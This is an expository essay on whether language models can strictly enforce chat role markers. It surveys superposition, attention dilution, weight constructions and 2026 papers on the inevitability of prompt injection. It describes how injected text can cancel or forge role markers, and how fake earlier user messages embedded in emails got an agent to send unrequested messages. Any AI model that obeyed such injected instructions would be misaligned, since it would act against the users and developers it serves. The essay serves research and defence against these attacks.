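Smolensky later proposed a way for vectors to represent symbols. Simply adding the symbols' vectors would lose their arrangement. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats.

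A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each word's vector, called the filler, by a vector for its place in the sentence, called the role. If f is a filler and r a role, the product f ⊗ r is a table that contains every number in f times every number in r. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1 0; 2 0] + [0 3; 0 1] = [1 3; 2 1]

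where a semicolon separates the rows. The reverse sentence gives [3 1; 1 2], so the two no longer coincide. To find the subject, one multiplies the table by (1, 0), which picks out the first column, (1, 2), or "cats". The recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. This remains true if the roles overlap and every number in the table depends on every word. A representation can therefore be fully distributed and lose nothing.

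"Role" here means a symbol's place in a structure, not a speaker. The same mathematics could apply to speakers, for example by binding "delete everything" to a vector for "tool" rather than "user". A chat format has only about five speakers, so their vectors could easily be independent in a space of thousands of dimensions. But exact recovery assumes that the vector holds only the bound pairs, and a language model's activations hold much more.

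### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens when a network has more to represent than it has dimensions. They call each property that the network represents a feature, and each feature has a direction in the space of activations. Their small networks had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

recovered features = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

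W holds one direction per feature, b is a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When all of them were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was rarely active, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions, is called superposition.

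In the pentagon, a threshold can remove the interference from one active feature, but not always from two. If the directions have length 1, each feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the two features opposite. When one feature is active, each neighbour reads 0.31 instead of 0. Adding a constant of −0.31 brings that reading to 0, and ReLU sets the negative readings to 0. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, their interference adds up to 0.62. The constant cancels only half of it, so the inactive feature still reads 0.31.

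An attacker can exploit such overlaps. As superposition formed in these small networks, their vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of this carries over to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) later ran three experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, an image recognition network, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of this vulnerability. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), it remains open whether trained networks mostly filter the interference out or use it. The answer matters for any claim about how a network behaves on all inputs. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard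 interference as a central obstacle to generalizing from an explanation of one output to the model's overall behavior.

In the toy models, superposition affected the least important features first, and features that were active more often got more room. Every token in a chat has a role, and the role matters for the reply, so a network might keep its role directions relatively clear of interference. But the comparison has a gap, because Ye and colleagues found that style also registers strongly along those directions.

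### How much text would cancel a marker?

For a rough calculation, consider activations with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap between two randomly chosen directions of length 1 averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√4096, or 1/64. Suppose a marker contributes 1 along its own direction, N other features of length 1 are active at the same position, and the network treats the text as marked whenever the total along the marker's direction is above 0.

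If N features each subtract 1/64 from the marker's signal, they subtract N/64 in total, so 64 of them cancel it. Random features mostly cancel one another, so their total is typically around √N/64, which reaches the signal's size of 1 only at N = 4,096.

| Other active features | Total if all oppose the marker | Typical total if random | Chance that random features cancel the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
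| 16 | 0.25 | 0.06 | Practically none |
| 64 | 1 | 0.125 | Below 1 in 10^15 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.25 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 1 | 16% |

The row for 64 features shows that a marker can be reliable without being secure, since text designed to cancel it would succeed every time even though ordinary text would essentially never do so. An attacker who could choose freely among a million random features would need only about 15, because some of them oppose the marker by much more than 1/64.

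These figures assume, for simplicity, that all features have the same strength and add up, that their directions are random, and that one weighted sum decides the outcome. In a trained network, related features can overlap far more than random ones. If a style feature overlapped with the opposite role by 0.5, two such features would cancel the marker. An attacker also has to find words that activate the features, which may be impossible for many combinations.

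Real networks also normalize each activation, rescaling it to a standard length before most computations. The marker and 64 roughly perpendicular features have a combined length of about √65, or 8.1, so rescaling to length 1 leaves about 0.12 along the marker's direction. This is still positive, so a cut-off at 0 works, but a later computation that needs at least 0.5 would miss the marker. Long or busy text can therefore weaken a marker even when nothing in the text opposes it.

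### Exact bits from continuous voltages

Digital computers also consist of parts whose states vary continuously, yet they follow strict rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this point with the VAX, a common computer of the time. Physically, it was a network that passed electrical activity between elements with approximate thresholds, much like the connectionists' networks. At the level of its programs, it was a conventional machine that processed symbols. They concluded that the continuous, approximate behavior of the parts is a matter of implementation and need not appear at the level of the symbols.

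Thresholds let circuits follow exact rules even though their voltages are noisy. In one long-established family of logic chips, a component sends at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The next component reads anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything from 2.0 volts up as a 1, so it reads the correct value as long as noise shifts the voltage by no more than 0.4 volts. Each component also sends out a clean voltage, which keeps small errors from building up over millions of steps.

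A network can do the same with two ReLUs:

g(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

The function g(x) is exactly 0 when x is at most 0.25 and exactly 1 when x is at least 0.75. Suppose a marker contributes 1 to x when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and all other text together shifts x by no more than 0.25. The output is then exactly 1 when the marker is present and exactly 0 when it is absent. Attention alone could not achieve this, because softmax gives every visible token some weight, but the computation after attention in each layer contains similar thresholds.

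Sums without any threshold can also produce a strict ranking if the weights are far enough apart. Linguists have used this idea to describe grammar. In *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages*, a grammar is a set of soft rules with positive or negative weights, and the correct analysis of a sentence is the one with the highest total. Suppose a network gave system instructions a weight of 8, developer instructions 4, user instructions 2 and instructions in tool results 1. Even if the lower three all conflicted with the system instruction, their total would be 7, so the system instruction would always outweigh them. But if each tool result counted separately, nine web pages with the same injected instruction would add up to 9 and outweigh the system instruction. The ranking is strict only if something limits how often the lower levels can count.

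### Is the disturbance bounded?

For any particular model, the total disturbance has a maximum, because the vocabulary is finite, the input has a maximum length, and normalization limits the size of the activations. So the third premise of the argument, that other tokens can always add enough to outweigh the marker, is not true in general.

A bound on the disturbance helps only if it is smaller than the margin. In the simplified model above, 100 active features that each oppose the marker by 1/64 subtract about 1.56. The function g tolerates a shift of a quarter of the marker's contribution, so withstanding this would take a contribution of at least 6.25, more than six times as large as before. In a real model, nobody can find the largest disturbance by trying every input, and the typical disturbance is a poor guide to the largest, as the row for 64 features shows.

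The comparison with chips also has a weakness. Noise in a chip is mostly heat and stray signals, which are unrelated to the program and which engineers can measure and shield against. In a language model, the disturbance is the rest of the conversation, which the network can't block because it must process that text to produce a useful reply. It would have to use the content while keeping it out of the few directions that carry the role. This is not mathematically impossible, but it is a demanding requirement, especially since the attacker writes part of the content.

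Elhage and colleagues give one reason to doubt that training would create such a margin. In their toy models, superposition was the best solution for the training data, so even an unlimited amount of the same data would leave the network open to attack. Harmful combinations of features are so rare in ordinary data that preventing them isn't worth the extra dimensions it would require. Training networks against attacks reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input, a size the researchers considered unreasonable. They did not try stronger methods.

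Protecting a role marker requires much less than removing all superposition. A developer could try to protect only the few directions that carry the roles, with little effect on everything else. But someone would have to aim for this deliberately and check that it worked, because ordinary training rewards correct answers on typical text, and a margin large enough for typical text can be much too small to stop an attacker.

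### Symbols in trained networks

Two papers from August 2026 provide the best evidence so far that networks develop something like symbols without being designed to. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether tensor products describe the activations of ordinary networks.

The researchers first guess which symbols an input contains and what place each one has. They then train an equation, built from tensor products, to predict the network's activations from those symbols and places alone. Finally, they replace the real activations with the predicted ones and check whether the network still gives the right answer. This could easily fail, because the equation is much simpler than the network.

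They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When they counted each letter's place from both ends of the list, the replacements gave the correct output at least 97% of the time on average for every type of network and task, and more than 99% in all cases but one. They then tested gpt-oss-20b on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of grammatical transformation. When they replaced the activations for the varying part of the input at every layer, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task.

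Next, they edited individual symbols. To turn "the economists stopped the polite tourists" into "the polite economists stopped the tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" describing the object and added those for "polite" describing the subject. The model should then respond as if it had read the second sentence. The table shows how often some of these edits worked.

| Edit to gpt-oss-20b's activations | Success rate |
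|---|---|
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Average over all 31 types of edit | 90.3% |

The equation usually also worked for combinations left out of its training data, such as a familiar letter in a place where it had not appeared before, although arithmetic in gpt-oss-20b was an exception. Networks therefore seem to combine symbols and places systematically rather than merely storing a separate feature for every pair.

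The other paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026), applied the same kind of equation to small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. The networks' task was to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The equation accounted for about 94% of the variation in the activations, yet the networks gave the correct output 99.97% of the time when they received its predictions in place of the actual activations. The missing 6% had little effect on the output, as one would expect if later computations filter out small deviations.

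For three large language models reading sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the equation accounted for more than 60% of the variation. Zhang and McCoy then compared it with activation patching, a method that copies an activation from one prompt into another to see how the output changes. Patches calculated from the equation had almost exactly the same effect as real ones, with correlations of at least 0.9998. This is strong evidence that the models use the structure, but weaker evidence that the rest of the activation is unimportant, because a calculated patch changes only one symbol and leaves the unexplained part of the real activation in place.

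### A close approximation is not a strict rule

McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice implement them only approximately. They call this view limitivism. To test how closely an equation captured gpt-oss-20b's activations, they trained a small decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from the model's activation at the final period. The decoder got the whole sentence right 71% of the time from the real activations and 96% of the time from the equation's predictions, which it had not seen in training. The researchers infer that the model's activations contain the symbolic structure together with deviations from it, and that the equation supplies a cleaner copy of that structure.

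The 90.3% average for the edits is harder to interpret. It may mean that the network treats its symbols inexactly, as McCoy and colleagues suggest, or that the equation describes exact symbols imperfectly. Even a score of 100% would not have established a strict rule, because the test inputs came from fixed templates with ordinary words and nobody searched for inputs that would break the structure.

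Neither paper tested speaker roles. The chat markers in McCoy and colleagues' prompts were the same for every input in a task, so the researchers had no need to model them. Their success with grammar makes it more plausible that a network could bind a sentence to "user" or "tool" in the same way. The network would still have to act on that binding when the sentence's wording suggested a different role.

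Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a related problem in 1988. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Connectionists could build networks with the same symmetry, but they could equally well build networks without it, so Fodor and Pylyshyn asked them to "specify a mechanism that is able to enforce the stipulation". The 2026 results show that training can produce symbol-like structure that no one stipulated, but McCoy and colleagues leave the mechanism behind it to future work. For a role marker, the mechanism would have to keep every disturbance from outside text too small to make the network mistake one speaker for another.

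## Could any setting of the weights enforce a role exactly?

For some simple rules about roles, one can write down weights that make a network follow the rule on every input up to a chosen length, and prove that it does. But training may never produce such weights. If it did, someone would still have to verify that the network follows the rule, and known methods can do that only for very small networks or very limited changes to the input.

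Three papers from 2026 argue that a model which reads trusted and untrusted text together can never be fully secure. Their proofs establish less than they appear to, but they do show that "obey the marked role" is hard to define for a model that must also use what it reads.

### How much attention leaks

Suppose an attention head should draw on one permitted token, such as a system marker, and ignore n others. Let the permitted token's score exceed every other score by D. Relative to the permitted token, each of the others then counts for e^(−D), so their combined weight is

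n·e^(−D) / (1 + n·e^(−D))

In exact arithmetic the leak is never zero, because e^(−D) is positive for every finite D. The leak also grows with the length of the text.

| Other tokens | Their combined weight, D = 10 | Their combined weight, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.0002% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 0.002% |
| 100,000 | 82% | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.2% |

With a gap of 10, a long document takes most of the attention away from the marker, even if nobody wrote it to do that. A larger gap helps a lot, because the gap needed to hold the leak at 1% grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of other tokens. The required gap is 11.5 when n is a thousand and 18.4 when n is a million.

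*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that this dilution is unavoidable as the number of tokens, n, grows. In a model with a finite vocabulary, each head has a largest and a smallest possible attention score. If these differ by δ, no token's attention weight can exceed e^δ/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

The researchers measured the spread of attention scores in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. The spread averaged 5.7 per head in the smaller model, and the maximum was 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger one. At a spread of 5.7, one token among 4,000 could get at most about 7% of the attention. At 14.8, it could get up to 99.8%, and this upper limit would stay above 1% until the text reached about 260 million tokens. Dilution is a serious problem for a typical head, but a few heads are sharp enough to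 pick out a single token in any realistic prompt.

### When rounding gives an exact zero

Computers round numbers, so softmax can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Software normally subtracts the largest score before applying softmax, so a token whose score trails the largest by D contributes e^(−D). The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is 2^(−149), and anything below half of that rounds to zero, which happens to e^(−D) once D exceeds 150 × ln 2, or about 104. If the software stores the softmax weights in half precision, a common 16-bit format, a gap of about 17 is enough.

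*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) uses this effect to make softmax select exactly one position. In its construction, a token's score depends only on its distance from the current position, so the wording of the text can't change which position the head attends to.

In an ordinary head, the words do affect the scores, so the zero is exact but conditional, because text that closes the gap makes the weight nonzero again. Rounding can also erase the marker itself. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives a limit on how many tokens can have a nonzero weight, since the weights sum to 1 and each nonzero weight is at least the smallest positive number in the format. This implies a generous limit of about 16.8 million tokens in half precision, but a marker whose score is more than 17 below the top score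 would get zero weight in a prompt of any length.

### One token in a long input

Hahn (2019) showed in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that if a network uses softmax and its other operations are smooth, replacing any one token except the last changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by the input length. Replacing a system marker with a user marker would therefore have less and less effect as the conversation grew. The same limit applies to each token an attacker writes, but an attacker can write thousands of them.

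Hahn also studied hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the token with the highest score. This removes the leak but creates another weakness. In any such network, if the input is long enough, fixing a small fraction of the tokens, say 1%, can make the output depend on only a constant number of the rest, because every head attends to the fixed tokens. An attacker might not be able to exploit this, since the proof relies on placing the fixed tokens at particular positions, and the input may have to be extremely long.

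These results apply as the input grows without limit, but real models all have a maximum input length. Hahn notes that for any maximum, one can construct a transformer that makes no mistakes on these problems, although a larger maximum requires more layers and heads or larger weights.

Deciding whether a string of zeros and ones starts with a 1 is the closest of these problems to reading a role marker, because the answer depends on one token. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that always gets it right. The paper also uses layer normalization, the rescaling described in the previous section, to make the network confident. Suppose the signal has shrunk after 1,000 tokens to 0.001 for "yes" and −0.001 for "no". If nothing else is present, rescaling turns these into 1 and −1.

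*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways around Hahn's limit: multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the length, rounding, layer normalization, and position signals that grow without bound. The paper relies on the same kind of threshold as the function g in the previous section, which removes errors of up to a quarter. The attention weights on the wrong tokens can therefore be nonzero, as long as they total less than a quarter. For a million tokens, a score gap of 15 is enough.

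A token belongs to system text if a system marker has occurred and no other role marker has occurred since. Yang, Chiang and colleagues prove that a softmax network in which each position sees only earlier ones can compute any condition built from "since" in this way. The computed value is exactly 0 or 1 at every position, provided that the attention scores grow with the square of the position. So some setting of the weights labels every token with its marked role without error, whatever the tokens are.

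### A strict rule written into the weights

Labelling text does not by itself enforce anything. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. The compiler works out which values each variable can take and translates each step into an attention head or a small feed-forward network. It then arranges these in layers and gives every variable its own dimensions, which nothing else may write to. This avoids superposition entirely but makes the activations much larger.

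One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". All scores in the relevant head are equal, so each of n tokens gets a weight of 1/n, and the head adds up a 1 for every "x" and a 0 for everything else. With a small change, this becomes a rule about roles. Let the head count markers that open tool text instead, and call the fraction x. If inputs have at most N tokens, x is either 0 or at least 1/N, and

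flag = ReLU(N·x) − ReLU(N·x − 1)

is exactly 0 if there has been no tool marker and exactly 1 if there has been at least one. With N = 100,000 and one marker in 100,000 tokens, N·x is 1 and the flag is 1 − 0 = 1. With one marker in 50 tokens, N·x is 2,000 and the flag is 2,000 − 1,999 = 1.

Suppose every tool call has to start with a particular reserved token. A large enough negative weight from the flag to that token's score will keep the score below some other token's whenever the flag is 1. Such a weight exists because there are only finitely many inputs of up to N tokens. If the decoding loop always picks the token with the highest score, this network will never start a tool call after reading tool output, whatever that output contains. If the loop samples instead, a gap above 104 between the two scores makes the reserved token's probability exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

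This is a role marker with hard semantics, enforced by weights alone. It works because the head's scores don't depend on the words, the flag has a dimension to itself, and the threshold is wider than any error. The rule even tolerates some forgery, since an attacker who faked a tool marker would only switch the ban on. (That could still be a nuisance, because it would stop the model from using its tools.)

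Much more complicated rules are possible too. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) showed how to build softmax transformers that simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, up to a chosen number of steps. The transformer writes out the steps as tokens. Its activations take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and its attention scores are far enough apart that neither softmax nor rounding changes any token it produces. Depth and width grow only with the logarithm of the length. They calculate that bfloat16, the 16-bit format many models use, is precise enough for contexts of around 10^38 tokens.

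For any rule about roles that someone can write as a program, there are therefore transformer weights that would apply it exactly, up to some input length. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model from a program, since nobody can write the program for ordinary conversation.

### Why training may not find them

Brösamle and Eckstein stress that a network that can represent something cannot necessarily learn it. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a standard search procedure. Models that could replace their notes with short summaries to keep the context short reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the context became too long. Larger models did better, as their theory suggested, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. The theory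 still overestimates what transformers learn on tasks that amount to tracking the state of a simple machine. Tracking which role is speaking is a task of that type, though a very easy one.

Veličković and colleagues saw a similar failure in a much simpler setting. They trained a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of at most 16. It focused sharply on the right item in sets of that size, but its attention became more evenly spread as they repeatedly doubled the set size. Chiang and Cholak also report that transformers trained to read the first token of a string can fail on longer strings.

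One reason is that training barely widens the gap once the leak is small. With 1,000 other tokens and a gap of 20, their combined weight is about two in a million, so widening the gap further would hardly reduce the loss. At a gap of 50, the combined weight is about 2 × 10^(−19). Training on ordinary examples is thus very unlikely to produce the gap of 104 at which 32-bit weights become exactly zero. It is more likely to produce the gap of 15 that is sufficient with a threshold, but the threshold must also be in the right place, and the gap must hold for text outside the training data.

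Switching a trained model to hard attention doesn't solve this. Veličković and colleagues point out that a head sometimes gives its highest score to the wrong token. Hard attention would then discard the right token, which softmax still gives some weight, so accuracy falls.

### The inseparability theorem

In June 2026, Pant, Lohani and Kumar announced a proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in standard models (*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*). The proof concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. They require these decisions to depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. If a request in plain English and the same request in a scrambled alphabet mean the same thing, the model must make each decision with the same probability for both. They call this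 property semantic-faithful control.

The proof has five steps:

1. Instructions and data share words. The word "the" has the same embedding in a system message as on a web page.
2. Texts with the same meaning can have different embeddings, as with the plain and the scrambled request.
3. Nobody can always tell from an embedding whether its source was trusted, because the two groups of embeddings overlap.
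4. The position that makes the decision gives some attention weight to untrusted text, so this text enters the computation.
5. Training covers finitely many versions of a request, but the number of possible versions is infinite or enormous. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared network can guarantee the property for all inputs. They exempt systems where outside code makes the decisions and networks that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by design, for example through typed attention.

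The third step uses a standard formula. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for guessing the source is

error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose that 60% of trusted tokens are "write" and 40% are "the", while for untrusted tokens it is 20% and 80%. TV is then 0.4. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for "write" and "untrusted" for "the", and it is wrong 30% of the time.

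This is correct for single tokens in isolation, but a network processes the whole sequence. The word "the" has the same embedding after a system marker as after a user marker, but because the sequences differ, the activations can differ after the first layer. The injectivity results showed that they almost always do. A marked sequence can therefore be unambiguous even if its individual words are not.

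For activations further inside the network, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. They argue that a network with no overlap could not process user text in the same space as instructions. But a single coordinate can remove all overlap. If that coordinate is 1 at trusted positions and 0 at untrusted positions, TV is 1 and the error is 0, while both kinds of text can still share thousands of other coordinates.

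They also measured the distance (maximum mean discrepancy) between the activations for system prompts and user messages in Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 texts of each kind. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at the last layer measured. They take this as a sign of substantial overlap, but this measure can have moderate values for distributions that don't overlap, so it can't establish overlap. The two sets of texts also differed in content, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a marker.

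The fourth step shows that untrusted text enters the computation, but not that it changes the decision. In the network with the tool flag, the head gives weight to every word of the tool output, yet the ban on tool calls still holds.

The paper's main gap is that it argues only that training cannot guarantee the property for some untested version of a request, but concludes that the property "fails" for that version. A thousand even outputs don't prove that a function always returns even numbers, but the function may simply double whatever whole number it is given, and then someone who reads its definition can prove that it always does. The theorem assumes that only finite training enforces the property, so it doesn't address whether suitable weights exist.

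Pant and colleagues also reject role markers as a solution because the markers are part of the shared vocabulary, so an attacker can include them in a message. The attacker can no longer do this once the application sanitizes its input, for instance with a strict tokenizer. Whether the network would mistake text that only resembles a marker for a real one depends on the weights, and the theorem doesn't establish this either way.

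Finally, a model can have semantic-faithful control without obeying roles, for example by following every injected instruction however the attacker encoded it. As noted earlier, training and testing on examples still can't establish a guarantee. In the paper's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused the harmful request under all five attacks, although the attacks changed the length and wording of the refusals.

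### Does a shared token stream make forgery inevitable?

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. Their Theorem 3.3 covers systems that receive trusted and untrusted text in one token stream and decide what counts as a command using only the tokens and the model's own computation, without proof of origin checked by a trusted component outside the model. They claim that any learned way of telling commands from data in such a system is forgeable, meaning that some text from an attacker will, with nonzero probability, make the model treat it as a trusted instruction.

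If an attacker can produce exactly the same sequence of tokens as the developer, the network receives the same input in both cases and must give the same output probabilities, whatever its weights. Exclusive writing is therefore a precondition for everything else.

With exclusive writing, the attacker can no longer produce the same sequence. The conditions of the theorem still seem to hold, because a strict tokenizer writes the markers but nothing outside the model checks them later. The proof sketch, however, relies on attackers who embed role markers, imitate system prompts or find other phrases that cross the learned boundary. Exclusive writing prevents attackers from embedding real markers. The authors assert that some imitations or other phrases will always work, but the tool flag is a counterexample, because no phrase can switch it off even though it depends only on tokens and internal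 computation.

The words "with nonzero probability" also make the claim weaker than it sounds. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every possible reply some probability, so even a model that nobody is attacking has a tiny chance of producing any given reply. Bhattarai and Vu say they don't expect attacks to succeed against every system. They argue that learned defences provide no deterministic guarantee, which is right for the defences that developers actually train.

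### When the marker is right and the answer is still unclear

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a different argument, which would apply even if every marker worked perfectly. Suppose an assistant receives an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the model may correctly identify it as coming from outside, but whether to pay still depends on whether the head of department did approve the refund.

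They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of a situation determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and under what conditions it may be passed on. An attacker can falsify any of these, for example by inventing an approval.

Their theorem compares two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same things. In one, the action is appropriate; in the other, an attacker has faked the evidence. The agent must act with the same probability p in both, so

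chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the legitimate action = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that pays 90% of such requests pays 90% of the fraudulent ones and blocks 10% of the honest ones. The same would be true of a human clerk who couldn't phone to check the approval. A trusted way to check it removes the problem, since the two situations then look different. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that the theorem doesn't prove that such indistinguishable pairs of situations exist in every system.

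The theorem allows a strict marker. An agent that never pays because of an email has p = 0 and obeys the rule perfectly, but it also ignores every genuine approval. The theorem rules out a policy that obeys the rule perfectly and still acts on every genuine approval.

Their most striking experiment is less relevant to this argument. An automated attacker had up to 45 tries per scenario to make an email assistant send a message when the user had only asked it to read. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by putting a fake earlier message from the user in the email. The application had marked the whole email as outside text, so a model that strictly followed the marker would have given the fake message no authority. These attacks exploited a failure to track where text came from, which role markers are meant to indicate.

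### Use the text but do not obey it

The refund example shows why it is hard to state what a strict marker should do. Noninterference, which requires that changing the untrusted input not change the output, is a good definition for other security problems. But a model that met this standard for documents would write the same summary of every document.

One could apply noninterference only to actions, so that a document may affect the wording of a reply but not which tools the model calls. This rule is precise, and a program can check it. But if the user asks the assistant to pay an attached invoice, the amount and account number must come from the document. An attacker who wrote the invoice can then choose where the money goes without giving the model any instructions.

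Another idea is to require the model to reply as it would if all instructions were removed from the document. Wallace and colleagues used a similar idea to train models to handle conflicting instructions. This requirement works for a news article with an injected command in the middle, but it fails when the task depends on the instructions in the document. A summary of a recipe has to include the recipe's instructions, and a translation of a letter has to include the letter's request for a reply. If the user wants a warning about suspicious emails, the model has to read the injection closely and report it.

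Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested that last case on about 4,300 human-written injections. They asked Llama-3.3-70B and SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist injections, to summarize emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any of the injections, but the original flagged 89.8% of them and the trained version only 54.6%. The trained version had apparently learned to disregard such text, although the user wanted it to use the text without obeying it.

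Resistance to obvious injections didn't extend to ordinary requests either. In another test, the user asked only for a summary, but a normal business email invited the assistant to send a reply. The original model sent one about half the time, and the trained version did so 85% of the time. When the email also claimed that the assistant had permission, the rates were 54% and 88%. The researchers suggest that the training may have targeted the typical form of an injection, which these emails lacked.

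Guo and colleagues' definition narrows the set of acceptable replies role by role, and it is exact once someone has specified which replies each role allows. Taken literally, though, it gives a web page some authority. If the user asks for a summary and the page contains an instruction to mention a certain product, the two are compatible, because some accurate summaries mention the product, so the model should follow both. A developer could prevent this by specifying that web pages allow every reply and so never narrow the set. The page would then affect which replies are acceptable only through the user's request, which allows just the accurate summaries of that page.

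That seems close to what people mean by using a text without obeying it, but it leaves "accurate" to be defined. A long page has many accurate summaries, and the page could still influence which one the model writes, for example by leading it to put the product first. Proving that a network never lets this happen would require a mathematical definition of a fair summary, whereas a few lines of code are enough to define a ban on tool calls.

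### What a proof about a trained network can cover

Even when a rule is defined exactly, someone has to show that a given trained network follows it. A certificate of robustness is a proof that the output stays the same, or within stated limits, for every input in some set, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs.

The basic method is to pass ranges instead of numbers through the network. If a value x can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the method works out a range for everything computed from it. These ranges always contain the true values, but they are often too wide. For example, simple range arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x in x − x as unrelated, so it gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 even though the answer is always 0. If every layer unnecessarily doubled the width of the ranges, they would be about 17 million times too wide after 24 layers.

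More refined methods track how the values are related. Researchers have used them to certify small transformers that classify short texts, typically against slight shifts in a word's embedding or swaps between listed synonyms. Five words with ten synonyms each give 100,000 versions of a sentence. A role marker would have to withstand any message a user might type, and those messages need not resemble one another.

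Hahn's limit on the effect of one token is also a certificate, and it holds for networks of any size. It improved on an earlier proof for a single layer with a single head, which assumed random embeddings. But for 24 layers and a score spread of 5.7, the average in the smaller Gemma model, the constant in Hahn's limit exceeds 10^133. Dividing that by a million tokens still leaves a bound too large to rule anything out. The true effect of one token is surely far smaller, but this proof cannot show that.

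Some certificates rely on code around the network. Suppose a filter recognizes a harmful message, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full text and on each version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed. One of these 21 versions is the original message, so the filter is certain to catch it, whatever tokens were added. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that add more than 20 tokens, or harmful messages that the filter wouldn't recognize on their own.

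An exhaustive check is feasible in the network's first layer, because the attention score between two positions there depends only on the two tokens and the distance between them. The gpt-oss vocabulary gives about 40 billion pairs of tokens for each distance, which a computer can check. This could prove, for example, that a certain head always gives a system marker a score at least 15 higher than any ordinary token. From the second layer on, a position's activation can depend on every token before it, so there are far too many cases to check.

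## Does building the role into the architecture or the surrounding code make it strict?

Building the role into the network makes the label strict, because the application supplies it separately from the text and no message can change it. But in most such designs, training still determines the label's effect. Two kinds of design give exact guarantees: masks that block attention completely, and ordinary code that limits or checks the model's output. Both guarantee something narrower than obedience to the marked role.

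An architecture does not enforce the role hierarchy if training could have given its labels the opposite meaning, so that the model obeyed web pages and ignored the system message.

### A role signal on every token

A role marker takes up only a few positions, so its signal may fade in a long text such as a novel. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, address this by adding a role vector to every token:

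input vector = embedding of the token + vector for its role

There are four role vectors, one each for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The application assigns one to each token. The vectors mean nothing at first, and training shapes them along with the rest of the network.

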